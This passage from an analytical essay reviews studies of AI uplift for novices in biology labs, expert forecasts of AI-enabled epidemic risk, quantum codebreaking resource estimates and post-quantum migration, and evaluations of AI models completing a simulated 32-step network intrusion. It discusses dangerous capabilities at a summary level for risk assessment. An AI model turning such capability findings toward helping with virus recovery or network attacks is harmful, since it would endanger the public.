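The limited evidence from smaller trials is consistent with this one. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos staff with no laboratory experience to carry out a common three-day procedure in bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still arise about a quarter of the time. The researchers also helped people who were stuck, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. An earlier version of the chatbot repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button that their machines did not have.

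AI makes a much bigger difference to work that people do on a screen. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of 57 beginners and eight sets of questions and computer tasks, those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In the same research, according to Hindustan Times, beginners with AI scored 28% on a virology troubleshooting test where leading experts had averaged 22%. The latest models scored 55 to 61% without human help. Part of that gap may be because those models were newer, but it also suggests that beginners leave much of a model's ability unused.

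The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has a similar result for written instructions. The odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with AI as for the internet group, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. The increase in the chance of success is smaller: if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the rate with AI would be 54%, or 2.7 times as high. The institute checked some AI-written plans in a laboratory and found that they worked, but this shows that a competent person can follow the plan, and the beginner who wrote it may not be competent.

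Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* also quotes the institute as saying that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI. Some novices in the study by Hong and colleagues succeeded too, with and without AI. The two findings would conflict only if the institute had found that novices with AI did clearly better than a group without it. The institute promises in its report to release more of these results later.

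AI models seem to have become more helpful with planning as they improved. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), describes two early studies. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild gain in accuracy that could have been chance, and the research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites a later trial in which scores were 2.53 times as high with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. These studies used different tasks and scoring, so the trend is suggestive at best.

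This evidence does not show how newer models affect people's work in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with models from 2026. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan using either the company's Beam model or a rival, Kimi K3. Those with Beam scored lower. The company compared the two models only on written plans, to see whether releasing Beam would add to the existing risk. Its own laboratory trials are at an early stage.

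In a piece published by METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, a co-author of the beginners' trial discusses why such evidence arrives late. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running. He thinks the shortage of people able to run such a trial is a bigger obstacle than money, and he would like to see one about every six months.

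He also warns that the trial addressed only one danger, a beginner gaining laboratory skills. Trained biologists might benefit more from AI than beginners do, because they can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question, or less, because they already know much of the information a model would provide. To find out, researchers would need to recruit teams of experts and measure their success at new work, which is harder than checking whether a student has followed an established method.

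### From a capability to a yearly risk

Laboratory success rates don't directly measure the danger to society, so researchers have mostly estimated it by asking people for their judgement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, questioned 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. It asked them how likely a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was in 2028, and how that would change if AI reached certain levels of ability. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the risk at 0.3% per year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several levels of ability, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

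AI models have since met that last condition, according to scores reported by Hindustan Times. This doesn't establish that the risk is now 1.5% a year, because the experts tied their forecast to a test score, and Hong and colleagues found that such scores can overstate how much a model helps a beginner in practice. The forecast also doesn't establish that AI would cause the added risk. Someone told to imagine that AI matches the best virologists may also imagine faster progress in everything else, and raise the estimate for that reason.

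Parry and colleagues, who work at the same institute, recorded how people revised their forecasts after learning the result of the beginners' trial. Beforehand, the 77 respondents gave a median risk of 0.3% for 2028, this time for an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Afterwards, the median fell to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. Respondents had overestimated the AI group's success fivefold but barely changed their estimates of the danger, so most of them probably thought that beginners account for little of it. The definition also covers accidental releases, and a trial of beginners has little bearing on those.

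The respondents raised their median risk estimate to 0.7% when asked to imagine a future trial in which 25% of an AI group and 5% of an internet group succeeded. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates a similar increase using a simple model based on historical cases and expert estimates. If AI let an extra 10 in every 100 science undergraduates make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped significantly with planning an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. The model equates this increase with about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies around two million deaths per epidemic.

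The beginners' trial found no sign of a 10-point gain but could not quite rule one out. At the upper end of its confidence interval, the AI group's success rate would be 2.62 times 6.6%, or about 17%.

All these numbers are opinions or rest on opinions. The middle half of Parry and colleagues' respondents gave initial estimates from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range that is lost when only the median is reported. Researchers will not soon learn who was right, because the chance of a century without such an epidemic is about 74% at a risk of 0.3% a year, and still 22% at 1.5%. Governments can use the forecasts to compare precautions, but should not treat them as measurements.

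### When text is enough

A discovery spreads through writing alone when it changes what readers can calculate or believe and they already have whatever else they need to use it. The idea that a nuclear chain reaction was possible spread this way in 1939. By the 1960s, a bomb design could too, at least among very good physicists.

The need for skill is a weaker barrier when beginners can quickly see that something has gone wrong and easily try again, as the participants could with living cells. It is a stronger barrier when an error stays hidden until the end, or when the only people who could explain it work in another building behind a guarded door. Secrecy makes this worse for anyone planning an attack, because the people who could help might also report them. A state can overcome the problem by moving experienced staff, as the Soviet managers did, but Aum had nobody with the right experience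 to move.

These barriers can fall without a new discovery. Companies can sell a kit or service that replaces a difficult step, much as ordinary manufacturing eventually became good enough to make centrifuges. AI may reduce the skill needed for analysis and troubleshooting before it does much for manual work. Materials and institutions change more slowly, and fissile material remains the best example of something people can't get from published information.

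The trial of beginners has little bearing on Esvelt's argument, which concerns people with training. The Livermore experiment is a closer comparison because its participants were trained, though they had never worked on the problem they were given. They solved the part that took only reading and calculation.

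## Observation: two cases now unfolding

Codebreakers, too, have solved a dangerous problem only in theory. They have known since 1994 how a quantum computer could break much of the world's encryption, but nobody is known to have built one large enough. Artificial intelligence systems already exist, but people disagree about how suddenly they could become dangerous.

### Shor's algorithm

Public-key cryptography lets two computers communicate securely even if they have never shared a secret. In RSA, a widely used form, the recipient publishes a large number N, the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone can use N to encrypt a message, but only someone who knows the primes can read it. N is typically 2,048 binary digits long, or about 617 decimal digits. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) reports that the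 best known attack with ordinary computers takes about 2¹¹² operations. At a billion billion operations a second, the attack would take more than 160 million years.

The mathematician Peter Shor found a much faster method by turning factoring into a search for a repeating pattern. Dividing the powers of a chosen number g (g, g², g³ and so on) by N leaves remainders that eventually repeat after some number of steps r, called the period. For N = 15 and g = 7, the remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1 before the sequence starts again, so r is 4. If r is even, N divides (g^(r/2) − 1) × (g^(r/2) + 1), which here is 48 × 50. The largest factor that 15 shares with 48 is 3, and the largest it shares with 50 is 5, which gives both primes. If a particular g doesn't work, one tries another.

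An ordinary computer has no fast way to find r when N has 617 digits, because the sequence can be extremely long. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, so it can hold a vast number of exponents in combination and compute all their remainders together. Reading the qubits at that point would give only one random result. Shor's algorithm first makes the possibilities interfere, like overlapping waves, and the ones that don't fit the period mostly cancel out. The computer can then work out r from what remains.

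The same approach breaks elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects web traffic, software updates and Bitcoin. Its keys are much shorter than RSA keys of similar strength, so a smaller quantum computer could break it. Some other encryption is far less vulnerable. The best known quantum attack on AES-128, which computers use to encrypt data once they share a key, would still need about 2⁶⁴ consecutive steps, which would take over half a million years at a million steps a second.

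### A falling estimate

Shor's algorithm was a sudden advance in knowledge, but it gave no one a usable capability. Operations on a good physical qubit fail about once in a thousand times, and breaking a 2,048-bit RSA key takes billions of operations. In 1995 and 1996, physicists showed that a quantum computer could correct its own errors by spreading each reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones. These extra qubits would account for most of the size of a codebreaking machine.

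Gidney and Ekerå (2019), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, estimated that 20 million physical qubits would be enough. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, reduced the number to about 900,000 under the same hardware assumptions. His machine would take about five days instead of eight hours, so the number of qubits multiplied by the running time fell by only a third. The change still helps anyone who finds it easier to wait a few days than to build a machine twenty times as large.

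Three estimates from 2026 are lower. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google researchers, considers elliptic-curve keys on hardware similar to Gidney's. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine made of movable atoms, which allow much more compact error correction. Its smallest design would take roughly a hundred times as long as its fastest. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a type of qubit that naturally resists one of the two main kinds of error.

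| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 2,048-bit RSA | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | 2,048-bit RSA | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | About 26,000 | Days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 2,048-bit RSA | 22,593 | 3.14 days |

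The last figure depends on optimistic assumptions. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for Alice & Bob, a company that develops these qubits, assume that each qubit can avoid the rarer kind of error for about 100 years. Nobody has measured anything close to that. If the qubits avoided it for only about an hour, the estimate would double to 45,000.

These improvements were fast, but they were not a large discontinuity. *Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) puts the 2010 estimate at about a billion qubits. The estimate then halved about every 1.6 years until 2019. At that rate, Gidney's result arrived roughly a year early, and the estimate for cat qubits would be about seven years early, still short of AI Impacts' ten-year minimum for a moderate discontinuity. The comparison is rough because the estimates assume different hardware.

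Today's machines have between a few hundred and a few thousand physical qubits. Cain and colleagues report that physicists have trapped 6,100 atoms at once but have run error-corrected computations with only about 500. The number of qubits is a poor measure of how close a codebreaking machine is, because the qubits also have to work together accurately for days.

### Why the danger could still come suddenly

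Babbush and colleagues expect the first codebreaking quantum computer to be "a singular discontinuity in the history of digital security". One reason is that longer keys offer little protection against it. By Gidney's estimates, breaking a 1,024-bit RSA key takes 742 logical qubits, while breaking a 2,048-bit key takes 1,399 and about six times as long. For an ordinary computer, by the usual estimates, doubling the key length in this way makes the attack about four billion times as hard. Anyone who could break a short key with a quantum computer would therefore probably be close to breaking a long one.

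The other reason is that many systems use the same few methods, so the danger would rise everywhere at once.

How much the risk of theft rose would depend on the type of quantum computer. Babbush and colleagues calculate that a superconducting machine could do half the work before a particular Bitcoin user's key was revealed, then finish about nine minutes afterward. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief could sometimes redirect a payment before it was recorded. Machines that use atoms as qubits are 100 to 1,000 times slower per operation, so they could probably attack only keys that had been public for a long time.

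Pappalardo and colleagues suggest a smaller test that could serve as a warning, a 512-bit problem that ordinary computers can already solve. It uses all the main parts of the full RSA attack and would take 6,656 of the team's qubits. If a company solved it with a quantum computer, everyone would know that a codebreaking machine was getting closer. A government that wanted to read other countries' messages would have good reason to keep the result secret.

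### Whether anyone used the warning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) did not ask for replacement methods until 2016, 22 years after Shor's discovery. It published its first three standards in August 2024. The methods they specify run on ordinary computers and rely on mathematical problems that no known quantum attack can solve efficiently. On 27 October 2026 NIST issued its final transition plan. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines*, NIST will discourage the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. The most sensitive federal systems must switch to new ways of agreeing on keys by the end of 2030, and to new digital signatures a year later.

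NIST says past transitions took 10 to 20 years after a standard appeared. At that pace, the current migration would finish between 2034 and 2044. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) finds that expert surveys place the first codebreaking machine around 2038 to 2040, while a model based on hardware trends places it around 2052. The migration could therefore finish well before the machine arrives or some years after.

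Even if migration finishes before a codebreaking machine exists, some secrets could be exposed, because attackers can record encrypted messages today and read them later. Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026) calls this tactic "harvest now, decrypt later". The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. Some secrets are at risk if x + y > z, where x is the number of years that information must stay secret, y is the number of years until migration is complete, and z is the number of years until a codebreaking machine exists. If migration takes until 2035 and the machine arrives in 2039, y is 9 and z is 13, so anything that must stay secret for more than four years is at risk. Medical records and many government secrets must last much longer than that.

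Progress has been uneven. Żarski and colleagues conclude that organisations can already replace key exchange at little cost. Cloudflare, a company that handles a large share of web traffic, reported in late 2025 that more than half of the traffic it carried from human users was protected this way. Digital signatures are harder to replace because the new ones are larger and some devices can't be updated. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office found that federal agencies had not prepared adequately or identified all their vulnerable systems, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA* (2026).

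Babbush and colleagues count over 1.7 million bitcoins locked with an early method that exposes the public key, many of them probably abandoned. A new standard cannot protect bitcoins whose owner has died or lost the private key.

There was a reasonable case for not choosing replacements too early. In 2022 researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a candidate that NIST was still considering. In July 2026 the designers of the signature method HAWK withdrew it after somebody found a serious weakness, although it had survived two rounds of review. If NIST had picked a standard in the 1990s, it might well have picked a bad one. The case for waiting doesn't excuse organisations that still don't know where they use vulnerable encryption. Hudson, president of the OpenSSL Corporation, which maintains widely used encryption software, points out in *Quantum computing's uncertain timetable*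 that finding this out is useful no matter when quantum computers arrive, because any encryption method may need replacing.

The warning was therefore useful, but governments and companies acted on it late. They have far more time than the physicists of 1939 did, and a defence that works against all known attacks, but they can no longer protect long-lived secrets that somebody has recorded.

### Secrecy again

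Google's researchers had published in full their earlier methods for breaking RSA, but in March 2026 Babbush and colleagues withheld the circuits for their elliptic-curve attack. They argued that defenders needed to know what resources an attack would require, not how to carry it out. To support their estimate, they published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets other people check a claim without seeing the secret behind it. The proof shows that their hidden circuit gave correct answers on 9,000 random inputs.

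The secrecy achieved little. According to Żarski and colleagues, an independent group openly published a method requiring similar resources in June. An online competition then invited anyone to improve the most resource-intensive step, scoring entries by multiplying the number of logical qubits by the number of the most demanding operations. By late July the best entry used 1,151 qubits and about 1.3 million operations. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (2026) records that on 12 November the leading entry used 1,227 qubits and about 723,000 operations, a score roughly 40% lower than July's.

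As in 1939, several groups were working on the same problem, so one group's silence gained only a few months. The published estimate may even have helped the others by showing them how good a circuit could be. The leak did little immediate harm, because nobody is known to have a computer that could run the attack.

### Two different nuclear analogies

Żarski and colleagues note that AI helped with some of this rapid progress. Many people also expect AI itself to advance suddenly, and some cite the atomic bomb as a precedent. Grace (2015) warns in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that this comparison can confuse two separate events.

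When a pile of uranium passes its critical mass, the reaction suddenly takes off. Yudkowsky and others have suggested that a single AI system could behave similarly once it became good enough to improve itself, with each improvement making the next one easier.

The second event is the jump in explosive power in 1945, which happened because there was no usable energy source between chemical and nuclear reactions. Older explosives also relied on chain reactions, so chain reactions alone cannot explain the jump. Grace adds that even if bombs had improved steadily over the seven years after the discovery of fission, each year would have brought about a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

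Neither event shows that AI will leap ahead. We can't learn from the history of explosives whether an AI system can improve itself quickly, and Grace sees no obvious equivalent in AI of the gap between chemical and nuclear energy. The comparison with a nuclear pile might still be right, but it would need evidence from AI research on how much a given improvement speeds up the next one, which corresponds to k in a chain reaction.

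### What past progress in AI looked like

AI Impacts examined two measures of AI progress and found no substantial discontinuity in either. One was the accuracy of programs that label photographs. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, cut the error rate in an annual contest from about 26% to about 16%, and most researchers in the field soon adopted its approach. Grace reports that AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, though the trend was very short because the contest had begun in 2010. The other measure, the strength of chess programs, rose smoothly except for one result in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend.

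Two measures are very little evidence. Even if 75% of all AI trends contained a large jump, a random pair of them would contain none about 6% of the time. An advance can also redirect a whole field without a large jump in test scores, as AlexNet did.

The transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017, is a better candidate for a single decisive innovation, because nearly all leading language models use it. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods had halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months since 2012. It estimated that the transformer cut the computing power needed by a factor of between 3 and 46, equal to roughly one to four years of progress at that rate.

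Gundlach and colleagues attributed much more of the progress to the transformer in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They trained models with and without various improvements and found that most of the improvements helped by about the same factor at any model size. The transformer's advantage over the previous design grew as the models used more computing power. When they extrapolated to the largest models of 2023, the switch to the transformer accounted for most of the gains they could explain.

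If this is right, a test on the small models of 2017 would have shown a modest gain from the transformer, and the rest of the gain appeared gradually as companies bought more computers. The jump in knowledge would then have come years before most of its effect on performance. This conclusion extrapolates from fairly small experiments, so it is less certain than the finding that the transformer helped.

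### A smooth index and sudden thresholds

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single index of AI capability. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024. The index shows no sudden leap in 2026.

Progress looks more abrupt on tests of hacking ability. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and take over. No model had finished all 32 before April 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in three of ten attempts.

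The institute's earlier results show steady progress towards this point. With the same limited computing budget, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. A simple model shows how gradual improvement can produce a sudden success. If a program has a probability p of completing each step and one failure ends the attempt, its chance of completing all 32 steps is p³². That chance is 3% when p is 90%, 19% when p is 95% and 52% when p is 98%. In real attacks, some steps are harder than others and a program can often try again, but a small gain in reliability can still turn an attack that nearly always fails into one that often works.

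OpenAI's own risk ratings changed quickly too. In February 2026 it first treated a model as "High" risk for cyberattacks, and in September it named GPT-6 Astra its first "Critical" model. Under OpenAI's 2025 definitions, a High model could remove obstacles to attacking reasonably well-protected targets. A Critical model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many strongly protected systems without human help. The seven months between the ratings only roughly measure how fast the models improved, because OpenAI judges its own models and gave the February rating as a precaution.

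Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argued that Mythos was in line with the existing trend. Epoch's index supports him on general capability. The evidence on cyber tasks is less favourable, since the institute reported in May that the newest models were above its earlier trend. An index that averages many skills can rise smoothly while one of them improves much faster.

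Being on trend would also not make the models safe. Rockets improved steadily, yet in 1957 they suddenly became able to cross an ocean. Marcus's argument is stronger against the claim that nobody could have foreseen the result. Anyone following the average number of completed steps could have expected a model to finish the attack eventually, though they probably could not have predicted the month.

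The institute said it could not tell whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended company, because the simulated network had no people defending it and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The danger also depends on how quickly defenders use similar models to find and repair flaws. AI companies can release a new model every few months, but a hospital may take years to replace old equipment.

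### Judging before the outcome

Historians of the bomb often rely on what scientists remembered after Hiroshima, when they knew who had been right. In quantum computing, the forecasts are on record before anyone knows the outcome. In 2025 Gidney estimated that breaking RSA would take about a million qubits, and wrote that he saw no way to reduce this by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about hardware. Within eighteen months, other researchers had published estimates at least ten times lower, including *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), which puts the requirement at 100,000 qubits. They all changed the hardware assumptions, so Gidney's statement still holds. But a government that had treated a million qubits as a safe minimum would have been relying on hardware designs not improving.

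People are also deciding how to respond to a danger they consider uncertain. Gidney supports phasing out vulnerable encryption after 2030, even though he does not expect a codebreaking machine by then, because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow". This is close to Szilard's view of Fermi's ten per cent, and Gidney has stated it before the outcome is known.

This evidence doesn't yet show whether the precautions are excessive or inadequate, and even the outcome may not settle it. In MeriTalk's *Experts Urge Federal Agencies to Move Faster on Quantum Defenses*, the lawyer Ari Schwartz compares the migration to the work that governments and companies did before 2000 to stop computers from misreading the date. Little went wrong that January, and people still argue over how much of the work was necessary. AI developers who restrict a powerful model face the same difficulty.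 If no attack follows, the restriction may have prevented one, or no attack may have been coming.
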